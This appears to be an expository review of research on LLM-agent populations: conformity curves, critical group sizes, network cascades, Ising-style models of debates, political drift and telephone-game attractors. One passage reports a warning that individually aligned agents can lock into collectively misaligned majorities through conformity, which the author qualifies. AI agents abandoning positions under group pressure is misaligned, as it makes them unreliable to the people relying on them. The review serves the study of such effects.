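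Whether this counts as directional drift depends on which quantity is measured. The size of the majority grows in every run, so anyone could forecast its direction from b. The net opinion rises in about half the runs and falls in the other half. This split is partly by design, since swapping the names removed the biases that decide the outcome in large naming-game groups. When a group starts with a clear majority, however, the initial state can predict which side will gain. For example, chance is very unlikely to reverse a 60–40 lead in a group of 1,000 with b = 1.5.

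### What happens when agents also have a preference

Most real questions are not a choice between k and z. The follow-up study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used nine newer models and 100 pairs of opposing positions, mostly political, in groups of 50. The response now needed a second number:

P(m) = ½{tanh[b(m + h)] + 1}.

An agent with a bias of h = 0.1 responds as if the net opinion were 0.1 higher than it is.

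With b = 1.5 and h = 0.1, an agent facing an even split picks the favoured option 57% of the time. A group that starts evenly split ends near +0.91, so the bias determines which option wins. But the equation has a second stable solution near −0.75, and a large group goes there if it starts below about −0.32. This means that if more than about two thirds of the agents start on the disfavoured option, they stay on it and most of the others join them.

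This second state exists only if b is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

h_c = √(1 − 1/b) − (1/b) artanh √(1 − 1/b),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is 0.14 for b = 1.5 and 0.43 for b = 3. At b = 3, an agent just inside the limit would choose the favoured option 93% of the time if the others were evenly split. Even so, a large enough majority can hold a whole group of such agents on the other side.

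Groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on the first from an even start, but virtually all runs ended on the second when 90% of the agents started there. On "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", the same model settled on renewable energy from every start tested. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region with two stable states for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Google's Gemini and 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. In a check on 20 random pairs per model, the formula correctly separated the pairs where a contrary majority lasted from those where it dissolved.

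A group can keep a majority opinion after the cause of that majority is gone. In one set of tests, 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined a group of 50 and later left, and the group kept the opinion they had pushed it toward. The remaining agents had no memory of the episode, but each could still see the majority it had produced.

De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that this work carries a warning: individually aligned agents can settle into "stable, collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". Testing models one at a time would not reveal such a state. However, "misaligned" here means only that a group holds the opposite of the position it would otherwise favour. The 100 pairs include cats against dogs, where settling on the less favoured option would be harmless. His warning matters when the preference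 comes from safety training, but even then the agents in the experiments named a position without acting on it.

The forecast for a particular topic also depends on how the prompt is worded. The S-shape remained across five wordings, but b and h shifted enough that a topic could have two stable states under one wording and only one under another.

A group of models may go wrong even if each would answer correctly alone. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a related study in which models judged simple images, for instance which of two lines matched a third. The models were always right alone, but they gave some wrong answers when the prompt said that a group had chosen the wrong line. They made more errors when the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges" than when it consisted of "kids" or "chatbots". So b can depend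 on who is in the majority as well as on the model.

### How large a group can agree

A lasting majority is not the same as full agreement. If everyone else already agrees, an agent still dissents with probability 1/(1 + e^(2b)), or roughly e^(−2b). A group of N agents then produces about Ne^(−2b) dissenters per round. If this number is well above one, somebody is nearly always out of line. Full agreement comes easily only when

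b > ½ ln N.

With b = 1.5, the threshold is a group size of about 20. Larger groups have to wait for a rare moment when all the dissenters conform at once, and the expected wait grows exponentially with N.

In most of the ten models, b also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues define the critical group size as the size at which b drops to ½ ln N. To show its effect, they started with 150 agents running Llama 3 70B and split any group that failed to agree by opinion. The groups kept splitting until they were small, and one with 25 agents then agreed quickly.

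The critical size rose steeply with a model's score on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The GPT-4 Turbo figure exceeds the roughly 200 people often given as the limit for an informal human group. The agreement time for 1,000 copies of GPT-4 Turbo comes from a single run, so the evidence is weakest at the largest size.

### A limit on reading weak majorities

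Itkin asked why a critical size should exist at all. If b stayed the same in groups of every size, then any b above 1 would give a lasting majority however many agents there were. A majority can disappear in large groups only if b itself falls below 1 as the list of opinions gets longer. He therefore places the critical size at b = 1, a looser standard than full agreement, and this is one reason why his figures are higher:

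| Model | De Marzo and colleagues: full agreement becomes impractical | Itkin: majority disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 agents | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | not tested | no limit found |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | no limit found |
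| GLM-5.2 | not tested | no limit found |

The two standards give very different results for DeepSeek, whose b stayed near 1.9 at every list length. By the formulas above, a DeepSeek group of any size would keep about 97% of its members on one side, but only groups of up to about 45 would easily reach 100%. Itkin warns that his method overestimates b in small groups, so his exact sizes are less reliable than the difference between models with a limit and models without one.

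All six models Itkin tested followed a strong majority, such as 75 against 25, in lists of every length. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 had trouble with weak majorities in long lists. A split of 550 to 450 has the same ratio as 55 to 45, so an agent that read the list perfectly would treat them alike. Itkin concluded that the critical group size reflects a limit on how well an agent reads a weak majority in a long list. When he tested this by adding the exact count to the prompt, GPT-4o's b stopped falling as group size increased.

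Other results complicate this explanation. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its sensitivity to weak majorities did not decline with group size. De Marzo and colleagues likewise found no major difference in simple counting tasks when they varied the length of the list. The models can apparently read the list when the task is to count. They may not count carefully when asked only for their opinion, which would explain all of these results, but neither study tested this directly.

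The limit may apply only to older models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 showed no decline in Itkin's test. In the follow-up study, b held steady or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. Larger models also tended to have a higher b than smaller ones from the same family. If this continues, groups will agree more readily as models improve, and they will be less likely to leave a position they reached by accident.

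### When a simple formula can replace each agent

The tanh curve is an example of a stand-in, a formula with a few adjustable numbers that replaces a language model in a simulation. Itkin fitted such formulas using a few hundred to a few thousand queries, for a few dollars in total, and asked when they correctly predict the whole group's behavior.

The error falls as 1/√N when all agents see the same signal. When each agent sees only its neighbours, the error depends instead on the network's structure and can grow as agents are added, because an average no longer describes what any particular agent sees.

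The design of a feed can therefore determine whether a population is easy to forecast. Itkin tested this on OASIS, a simulated social network with two ways of choosing posts. When every agent saw the same ranking of popular posts, the forecast error almost disappeared in large groups. When agents saw posts that matched their community's interests, some error remained until he modelled each community separately.

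He also tried the method on Smallville, a simulated town with 25 language-model residents, where news of a party had reached 13 of them by word of mouth. His stand-in gave 11.4 on average, which is close, but the result depends on his guess of how many acquaintances each resident had.

Itkin wrote down many of his predictions before running the tests, but he stored them in his own repository with the results, so outsiders cannot confirm which came first.

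### Cascades on a network

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied the harder case, in which agents see only their own contacts. They placed 1,000 agents on a network and gave a few of them a post to share. Every other agent learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, then chose whether to share it too. An agent that declined got another chance whenever more of its contacts shared the post. The cascade ended when no new agents shared the post in a round.

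Each of the four posts was a single sentence: "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun". The agents were connected in three kinds of network. Two had randomly placed links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few hubs had many more, up to 155. All agents ran Mistral 7B, a small open model, with instructions to act as a user who tries to maximise engagement.

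To predict the cascades, Baumann and Starnini measured f(s, k), the probability that an agent shares a post when s of its k contacts have shared it. They queried the model 200 times for each combination of s and k, using 147 different values of k, which took about two million queries per post.

An agent's probability of sharing a post depends on both the percentage of its contacts who shared it and how many contacts it has. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared, also 20%, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30% of them (about 6) had shared, but agents with 152 contacts needed only about 10% (about 15). Neither a fixed percentage nor a fixed number of sharers therefore predicts when an agent will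 share.

A post's content mattered most for agents with few contacts. If one of three contacts had shared the post about guns, an agent shared it 82% of the time. For the other three posts, the figure was 23% or less.

### From single decisions to a whole cascade

Because an agent can get several chances, its probability of having shared by the time s contacts have done so is

F(s, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(s, k)].

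If each chance were 20%, for example, an agent would have shared by the third one with a probability of 49%.

The next step is a mean-field prediction that keeps track of how many contacts agents have. Let ρ be the share of agents that start with the post, and q the probability that a link leads to an agent that ends up sharing. Then

q = ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ_k w_k A_k(q).

Here w_k is the probability that a link leads to an agent with k contacts, and A_k(q) is the average of F when each of that agent's other contacts shares with probability q. q appears on both sides, as m does in m = tanh(bm), and the solutions are the steady states of the process. A cascade grows from its starting agents and stops at the lowest solution.

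If the starting share is slightly too small, the cascade stalls early. A slightly larger share can remove the low solution, and the cascade then spreads to most of the network. Depending on the post, the starting share needed to reach half the agents ranged from about 6% to 15% on the network with hubs, and from about 6% to 21% on the random network with five contacts per agent.

On the sparsest network, only the post about guns jumped. Each new sharer of that post caused 0.79 further shares among contacts who had seen no other sharer, compared with between 0.03 and 0.33 for the other posts. When this number is above 1, a post spreads widely from even a tiny start, and 0.79 was close enough to 1 for the post about guns to spread from 1.6% of agents to about 73%.

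The predictions closely matched full simulations in which the language model made every decision, although two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. As in the majority experiments, a close match is unsurprising because the agents have no memory and see only two numbers. It is more informative that the prediction fails badly when one of those numbers is missing.

### Why averaged responses mispredict

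Baumann and Starnini tried applying one response curve to every agent. They averaged their curves over all the numbers of contacts that occurred in a network, giving each number equal weight. On the network with hubs, agents with ten or more contacts make up 11% of the population but supply 94% of the weight in this average, because most of the different numbers of contacts are ten or more. The average agent therefore behaves like a hub. It becomes more likely than not to share "Migration must be limited" once 20% of its contacts have, whereas the typical agent needs 37% to 46%. The averaged curve predicted that every post would sweep this network starting from 1% of agents or fewer, but the accurate prediction required 4% to 13%.

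The averaged curve can also predict too little sharing. On the sparsest network, it gave an agent with one sharer among three contacts a 45% chance of sharing the post about guns, instead of 82%, and it failed to predict the cascade at all.

Giving every number of contacts equal weight is crude, and better weights reduce the error. Across the twelve combinations of post and network, the average error in the predicted final share of agents was 14 percentage points with the plain average. It fell to 9 when common numbers of contacts counted more, and to 8 when the weights also reflected how often a cascade reaches agents with that many contacts. No version removed the error in all cases.

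Measuring the response in one large group, as De Marzo and colleagues did, works no better here. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. Every post spread throughout every network, even from the smallest starting group, when they matched responses by the percentage of contacts who had shared it, but posts hardly spread at all when they matched by the number of sharers.

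Averaging is accurate only if all agents have the same number of contacts, and the error grew as the researchers made those numbers more unequal. The error is largest near a tipping point, because each extra sharer leads to more. If one extra sharer directly causes 0.5 others, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 extra sharers. If each causes 0.9 others, the total is 10. Small mistakes in the measured response therefore matter most when forecasting whether a post takes off at all.

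### What a cascade forecast leaves out

In this design, agents cannot undo a share. The number of sharers can only rise or stay the same, so the rules fix the direction before any agent is queried. Baumann and Starnini usefully forecast how far a post spreads and how many initial sharers it needs, but their result is not evidence that populations of agents drift in a particular direction. It also comes from one small model and one prompt. Agents with memories or different personalities would need further measurements, and real networks contain many groups of three mutual contacts, which make this kind of prediction less accurate.

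In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) also measured an S-shaped response to the number of peers who endorse a claim. The response depended on the claim's plausibility, its source's reliability and the agent's disposition. Claims spread further on clustered networks than on random ones, and a consensus was far harder to remove than to establish.

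Groups are even harder to predict when agents hold degrees of belief and can revise them in both directions. A classical assumption is that each agent moves toward the average belief of its neighbours. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), this rule predicted single steps reasonably well but predicted the wrong final state for the group. A small error that is always in the same direction is easy to overlook in one step, but it accumulates over many. In the paper's simulations of up to 10,000 agents, populations built on four of the eight models confidently adopted false claims.

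## Exchanging opinions on mathematics and politics

The agents in the majority-following experiments gave no reasons for their choices and treated all other agents alike. In *Physics of Agents*, El and colleagues (2026) gave agents personas, let them argue, and told each agent which others it usually agreed with. The groups discussed competition mathematics or political statements, so the results show whether discussion makes a group more certain, more accurate, or more left- or right-wing.

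### How the discussions worked

Each group had 32 agents running the same small model: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemma 3n, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B or Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For political statements, each agent received a short, survey-based profile of a person, with details such as age, region, income, religion, party and temperament. For mathematics, each agent's prompt described it as an expert and included one solved problem, different for every agent.

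A network determined which agents exchanged messages. In most of the networks, some ties were friendly and others unfriendly. An agent read messages from friendly contacts under a heading that said it tended to agree with these sources, and messages from unfriendly contacts under the opposite heading. After an initial vote, the group went through eight rounds:

1. Every agent wrote a two-sentence message defending its current answer.
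2. Every agent read the messages from its contacts.
3. Every agent answered the question again in one word, without reasoning. The program asked five times, and the majority of the five answers became the agent's new position.

Agents remembered nothing else from earlier rounds. Each of the 40 mathematics problems had a right answer and a plausible wrong one to choose from, and each of the 20 political statements had the options "agree" and "disagree". El and colleagues kept only the questions on which answers varied most when the agents were asked repeatedly, because agents with fixed answers would have nothing to discuss. Their results therefore describe questions that the models answer inconsistently. The main analysis covers 9,600 runs, including four runs of each combination of model, question and network.

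### Conviction and the three regimes

Net opinion alone cannot distinguish an undecided group from an evenly divided one, so El and colleagues also measured conviction, which is the average squared opinion:

c = (x₁² + … + x_N²)/N.

Here xᵢ is the average of agent i's five answers, with each answer counted as +1 or −1. An agent that gives the same answer all five times has an opinion of +1 or −1, and one that splits three to two has an opinion of +0.2 or −0.2. Groups of four agents are enough to illustrate the three regimes:

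| Regime | Opinions of four agents | Net opinion | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Polarization | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Consensus | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Conviction rose during the discussions for all four models, in both mathematics and politics. El and colleagues report that most groups started out indifferent and that the share of groups in consensus grew steadily.

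The rise in conviction is well supported, but the names of the regimes are misleading. For each model and subject, El and colleagues chose cut-offs that put a third of all observations in each regime. With GPT-4o-mini and political statements, any group with a conviction below 0.96 therefore counts as "indifferent". This includes a group in which 29 agents give the same answer all five times and the other three do so four times out of five, since its conviction is 0.94. With Gemma and mathematics, a group counts as polarized even if 31 agents are unanimous and the last one agrees with them four times out of five. The regimes show how a group compares with others that have the same model and subject, not how undecided or divided it is in absolute terms.

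### A magnet as a model of a discussion

To explain these changes, El and colleagues adapted the Ising model, which physicists developed in the 1920s to describe magnets. Each atom in the model points up or down, and the energy of the magnet is lower when neighbouring atoms point the same way. In the version for discussions, energy stands for pressure on the agents:

E = −(sum of J_ij sᵢ sⱼ over all pairs) − (sum of gᵢ sᵢ over all agents).

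The position sᵢ is +1 or −1. The tie J_ij is +1 if two agents are friendly, −1 if they are unfriendly and 0 if they are not in contact. The first part is social pressure, which falls when friendly contacts agree and unfriendly contacts disagree. The second part is personal pressure, which falls when an agent takes the side it already leans toward. The number gᵢ measures this leaning, and El and colleagues estimate it from the agent's profile and the question.

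Agents usually move toward lower pressure, but not always. If h is the total pull toward +1, an agent chooses +1 with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−h)).

This logistic curve has the same S-shape as the response curve in the majority-following experiments, but here each agent responds to its own contacts instead of the whole group.

In the simplest version, unfriendly contacts push an agent away exactly as hard as friendly contacts attract it. The language models did not behave like this, so El and colleagues used three couplings, or strengths of influence:

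h = (β₀ + β₊)F + (β₀ − β₋)U + g.

F is the sum of the friendly contacts' positions and U is the sum of the unfriendly contacts' positions. β₀ is the pull of any contact, β₊ is the extra pull of a friendly one, and β₋ is the push away from an unfriendly one.

Suppose each friendly contact has a total weight of 2 and each unfriendly contact has a weight of 0.4, which is close to the values for Llama 3.1 on mathematics. An agent leans slightly toward −1, with g = −0.5. Its one friendly contact is at +1 and its two unfriendly contacts are at −1. The total pull is

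h = 2 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) − 0.5 = 0.7,

so the agent chooses +1 with a probability of 67%. Its personal leaning alone would give 38%. If the friendly contact switched to −1, the total pull would be −3.3 and the probability would fall to 4%.

The unfriendly contacts in this example pull the agent toward their side, although its prompt describes it as tending to disagree with them. The fitted weight for unfriendly contacts was positive, meaning that they attracted the agent, in six of the eight combinations of model and subject. The weights ranged from −0.47 to 0.73 for unfriendly contacts and from 0.99 to 3.03 for friendly ones. Unless agents' personal leanings keep them apart, two opposing camps can last only if unfriendly contacts repel about as strongly as friendly ones attract. Since the repulsion was weak or absent, most groups moved toward consensus.

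### Critical temperature

Physicists use temperature to describe how much random noise disturbs a magnet. El and colleagues added it to their rule by dividing the total pull h by a temperature T, so that P = 1/(1 + e^(−h/T)). The rule fitted to the real discussions has T = 1. When h = 2, the probability that an agent chooses +1 is 88% at T = 1 but only 55% at T = 10.

They then simulated the fitted rule at 41 temperatures and measured how much the size of the net opinion fluctuated. The fluctuations are small at low temperatures, because the group is locked into one arrangement, and at high temperatures, because noise keeps the net opinion near zero. The fluctuations peak in between, at the critical temperature, which on average was above 1 for every model and subject. Below the critical temperature, indifference is unstable, because an agent that agrees with its contacts rarely switches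 back.

This result adds little independent evidence for rising conviction, because El and colleagues fitted the rule to discussions in which conviction was rising. They also used a rule based on eight rounds to simulate 500 steps, and did not check the simulations against equally long discussions.

A peak in fluctuations is not enough to show that agents influence one another, either. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) placed agents on a square grid and asked each to choose "yes" or "no" after seeing its four neighbours' choices. All three models tested had a peak, including Phi-4 Mini, whose agents were almost unaffected by their neighbours. Their shared preference for one label simply faded as the temperature rose. Such a preference also outweighed the neighbours' influence in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models El and colleagues used. At the lowest temperature,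 De Nobili's fitted values imply that a Llama agent would choose its preferred label about 94% of the time even if all four neighbours chose the other. However, the agents on the grid had nothing to discuss. In the discussions about mathematics and politics, contacts mattered much more, and predictions that ignored them were close to chance for three of the four models.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) varied the noise in real debates by adjusting sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's answers are. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents proposed stock portfolios and revised them over several rounds. At a low temperature, the agents' initial preference for American shares became a consensus within one or two rounds, but it had less effect at higher temperatures. This fits an Ising-type model in which conformity amplifies a small shared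 bias when noise is low.

### Movement toward correct answers

On mathematics problems, groups switched from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse for all four models. The improvement was largest for Gemma, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. El and colleagues attribute the improvement to correct agents having more influence. When they fitted separate couplings for right and wrong contacts, a friendly contact with the right answer had 11% to 17% more influence than one with the wrong answer, depending on the model.

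This appears to conflict with *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), which argues that debate alone should not make agents more accurate on average. In the paper's theoretical model, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current value. Suppose every agent gives the right answer 60% of the time and treats each answer it reads as one more piece of evidence. On average, 60% of the new evidence supports the right answer, so the expected belief stays at 60%.

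Choi and colleagues also tested five-agent debates on seven benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 62% for a single agent, 69% after two rounds of debate and 68% after five. A majority vote among five agents that never communicated reached 72%.

The martingale result assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if agents express confidence and those with the right answer tend to be more confident. The greater influence of contacts that have the right answer would also raise expected accuracy.

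But the fitted couplings do not prove that agents recognise better arguments. El and colleagues describe each question by only three numbers when they estimate agents' personal leanings, so they cannot estimate a separate leaning for every problem. If agents move toward the right answer for other reasons while many of their contacts already hold it, the fit may overstate the contacts' influence.

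Agents first answered without any working, so the messages were their first opportunity to give reasons. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra computation, a possibility that El and colleagues raise. The movement toward correct answers is well established in their setting, but its cause is uncertain because they had no control like Bertalanič and Fortuna's, in which agents saw only their own earlier answers.

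### The rightward shift

Political statements have no correct answer, so El and colleagues labelled each one by whether agreeing with it was left-wing, right-wing or neither. For example, "Billionaires should not exist in a just society" leans left, and "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy" leans right. They then counted how many groups had a right-leaning majority before and after the discussion.

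| Model | Right-leaning majority at start | After eight rounds | Switched from left to right | Switched from right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | 75% | 96% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | slightly lower | 13% | 15% |

Three of the four models moved right. The starting points differed widely even though all the models received the same set of profiles.

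Each row covers 480 runs but only 12 statements, with 40 runs each. If every run on a single statement switched sides, the total would change by about 8 percentage points. One statement could therefore account for the whole shift in GPT-4o-mini, two for Qwen's and three for Gemma's. El and colleagues do not report the shift for each statement, so it is unclear how widely it applies. Some labels are also debatable, such as "right-wing" for opposition to farm subsidies.

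### Could a tendency to agree explain the shift?

Agents might agree with statements more often as a discussion goes on. Of the 20 statements, agreeing is left-leaning for eight, right-leaning for six and neither for six, so more agreement would shift the overall result slightly to the left. El and colleagues removed this imbalance by using the six right-leaning statements and six of the left-leaning ones, chosen at random. A group that agreed with all 12 would count as right-leaning on exactly half of them.

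This balance does not cancel the effect completely. Let r be the share of runs with a right-leaning majority. If a fraction q of the groups that disagree with a statement come to agree with it, regardless of its content, the new share is

r + q(½ − r).

The share moves toward one half but never past it. A growing tendency to disagree has the same effect.

This is enough to explain most of GPT-4o-mini's shift. Suppose its groups initially agreed with 36% of right-leaning statements and 76% of left-leaning ones, which gives a right-leaning majority in 30% of runs. If a quarter of the disagreeing groups then came to agree, 8% of all groups would switch from left to right and 3% from right to left, which matches the real figures. I chose the starting percentages to fit, so the calculation only shows that the explanation is possible.

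A uniform tendency to agree or disagree cannot have caused the shifts in Qwen and Gemma, because both started above 50% and moved further from it. Gemma's final figure of 96% also means that its groups rejected left-leaning statements in at least 92% of runs, so they were not agreeing with everything.

A growing tendency to agree could still affect some answers more than others. If Gemma agents firmly opposed the left-leaning statements but were undecided about the right-leaning ones, it would change only their answers to the right-leaning statements. Reporting the two sets separately would test this, since a political shift should also increase disagreement with left-leaning statements. Asking about each statement and its negation would be another test, which *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) used for 12 topics. However, language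 models may not prefer to agree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a bias toward answering "no", whether or not "no" meant disagreement.

The lack of a shift in Llama is weak evidence against a general movement to the right, because Llama agents gave the same label in 87% of their political answers. On a balanced set of statements, an agent that always gives one label counts as right-leaning half the time, whatever its politics.

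GPT-4o-mini was the only model that began on the left, so a return from a left-leaning start could explain only its shift. Gemma began on the right, so its groups may have amplified an existing majority. Qwen began almost evenly split, so its shift is the hardest to explain in either of these ways.

The Ising-type model does not identify the cause. Its social terms are symmetric between the two sides, so if all of an agent's contacts switched sides, the social pull on that agent would reverse without changing in strength. Any consistent political direction must therefore come from agents' personal leanings or from something the model omits, such as the content of the messages. El and colleagues tested whether correct answers were more persuasive in mathematics, but they did not run a similar test for right-leaning messages.

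### Other discussions move in other directions

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had one Republican, one Democratic and one neutral agent debate climate change, gun violence, immigration and abortion. They used five models, including GPT-4o-mini. Republican agents generally moved toward the Democrats' positions, while the Democrats changed little. However, on most topics, the Republicans moved left only when the program announced the closing statement. Otherwise, they continued to move right.

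*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) measured how often Llama and Qwen models adopted a position that a user argued for. Over five turns, adoption rose from 40% to 68% for progressive positions and from 7% to 27% for conservative ones, so the gap widened from 33 to 41 percentage points.

The direction can also depend on the topic. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), groups tended to turn against bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most agents started on the other side. These studies make it unlikely that language-model discussions move right in general, but they differ in their models, personas and questions, so they do not show that the rightward shift is an error.

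Agents do not always move toward consensus either. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. They measured opinions with six statements, three favouring each side, so that agreeing with everything gave a neutral score. The standard deviation of opinions started at 0.47 and fell to 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only to 0.36 with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.

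Agents in their control groups answered the same questions without discussion and saw only their own earlier answers. The spread among Claude Opus 5 agents still fell to 0.14, about the same as the 0.16 they reached with discussion. Among GPT-4.1 agents, the spread rose to 0.60. Apparent consensus can therefore form without social influence. Repeated questioning could not have this effect in El and colleagues' experiment, because agents did not see their earlier answers.

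Discussion had a clearer effect on agents with strongly committed personas. All the Claude Opus 5 agents stayed on their assigned side when questioned alone, but only 60% did so after a discussion. All the GPT-4.1 agents stayed on their side in both cases.

### How well the model predicts opinions

Agents in El and colleagues' groups rarely changed position, so a rule that predicts no change would usually be right. To make the test harder, the researchers used balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over four cases: agents that stay at +1, stay at −1, switch to +1 and switch to −1. Predicting no change from one round to the next always scores 50% on this measure.

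| Prediction rule | Next round | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Three couplings | 75–86 | 61–77 |
| One coupling | 50–78 | 48–69 |
| Average opinion of the whole group | 54–74 | 55–68 |
| Personal leaning only | 45–61 | 45–61 |
| No change | 50 | 53–65 |

The ranges cover all four models and both subjects, on questions that El and colleagues had not used for fitting. Knowing which agents are connected clearly helps to predict an agent's next position. The advantage is less consistent over a whole run, because the rule is given only the initial opinions and its errors accumulate. It beat the best of the three simplest rules by 10 to 13 points for GPT-4o-mini, but by about 1 point or less for Gemma on mathematics.

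The rule also worked on new kinds of network. For GPT-4o-mini on square grids, triangular grids and networks with a simpler mathematical structure, it scored 85 to 98 for predicting the next round and 60 to 89 for predicting whole runs.

El and colleagues also fitted the rule to a mixed group of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On new questions, it scored 82 for predicting the next round in politics and 80 in mathematics. Over whole mathematics runs, it scored 67, below the 71 scored by the simpler rule based on the group's average opinion. The test used a single network, and El and colleagues do not report whether the mixed group moved to the right.

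### Why identical groups end differently

El and colleagues ran every group four times with the same profiles, question and network, but the runs often followed different patterns. For example, a group might keep its majority in one run and switch sides in another. The runs differed only because of randomness in the agents' answers and messages, but an early change in one agent's position alters what its contacts read, and those contacts can pass the effect on.

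The mix of outcomes across many runs is much easier to forecast than the outcome of a single run. Suppose a group has a 70% chance of keeping its majority and a 30% chance of switching. Two runs with the same setup will end the same way only 58% of the time, and even the best possible forecast will be wrong in about 30% of individual runs. Across 1,000 runs, however, the share that keep their majority will almost always be between 67% and 73%.

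To forecast this mix, El and colleagues started from each group's real initial opinions and drew every later position at random from the fitted probabilities. They sorted the simulated runs into five patterns, such as a lasting majority, a lasting split and a change of majority. The predicted share of each pattern differed from the real share by an average of about 3 percentage points in mathematics and 5 in politics. The largest error was about 10 points.

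The network sometimes makes the outcome more consistent. In one example, a group kept its initial majority in all four runs on a random network, but the majority switched sides in all four runs on a square grid. El and colleagues describe such cases as uncommon.

These forecasts need the group's first vote and couplings fitted to earlier discussions with the same model, so they are a weaker test of the theory than a forecast from isolated agents would be. Nobody used them to predict the rightward shift before it appeared.

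## Rewriting and conversing in long chains

The groups described so far had to choose between two words or positions, but agents that write freely can change in many more ways. The simplest way to study such changes is a transmission chain, in which one model rewrites a text, the next rewrites the result, and so on, as in the children's game of telephone. Psychologists have used these chains with people since Frederic Bartlett's experiments of 1932.

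A chain isolates the effect of repetition. Every model receives the same instruction and only the latest text. The models don't change, unlike when developers train new models on generated text.

### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps. They used six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, and 20 human-written texts: scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write an original text inspired by it, or to continue it. After every step, software measured four properties:

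- **Toxicity:** the probability, from 0 to 1, that the text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.
- **Positivity:** the emotional tone, from −1 to +1.
- **Difficulty:** roughly how many years of schooling a reader needs.
- **Length:** the number of characters.

One starting text was a furious comment telling another user that he was no friend. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the message still ended the friendship, but more politely. In a separate chain that used the prompt "continue this text", the comment had become a tribute to a dead friend after 50 rounds.

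Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero with every model. On average, texts got shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B. The first step sometimes predicted later results poorly. When the instruction was to take inspiration from the text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but Llama 3 8B's was much less toxic after nine.

### The position and strength of an attractor

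Suppose that a property has an attractor at 0.7 and that each step closes 20% of the remaining gap. After t steps, a text that started at x₀ is at

x_t = 0.7 + (x₀ − 0.7) × 0.8^t.

A text that starts at 0.2 reaches about 0.54 after five steps and 0.65 after ten. The first step moves it by 0.1 and the tenth by 0.013. A text that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.77 after five steps. The direction depends on which side of the attractor the text starts on, and the movement slows as the text gets closer.

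Real chains also vary at random. If each step in the example adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the texts end up scattered around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05, no matter how long the chain runs. Without the pull, the standard deviation would reach 0.21 after 50 steps and keep growing.

To estimate attractors from their data, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the first and last texts of each chain:

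final value = I + s × initial value.

The attractor's position is I/(1 − s), the value that the line leaves unchanged. Its strength is 1 − s. At a strength of 1, the starting text has no effect on the average final value. At a strength of 0.5, half the initial gap to the attractor remains after 50 steps, equivalent to closing about 1.4% of the remaining gap per step.

By this definition, Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. Attraction was strongest for toxicity. It was also stronger when the instruction left more freedom, with "continue" producing the strongest attractors and "rephrase" the weakest. Further tests with Llama 3 8B gave similar results with 100 starting texts and with five other wordings of each instruction.

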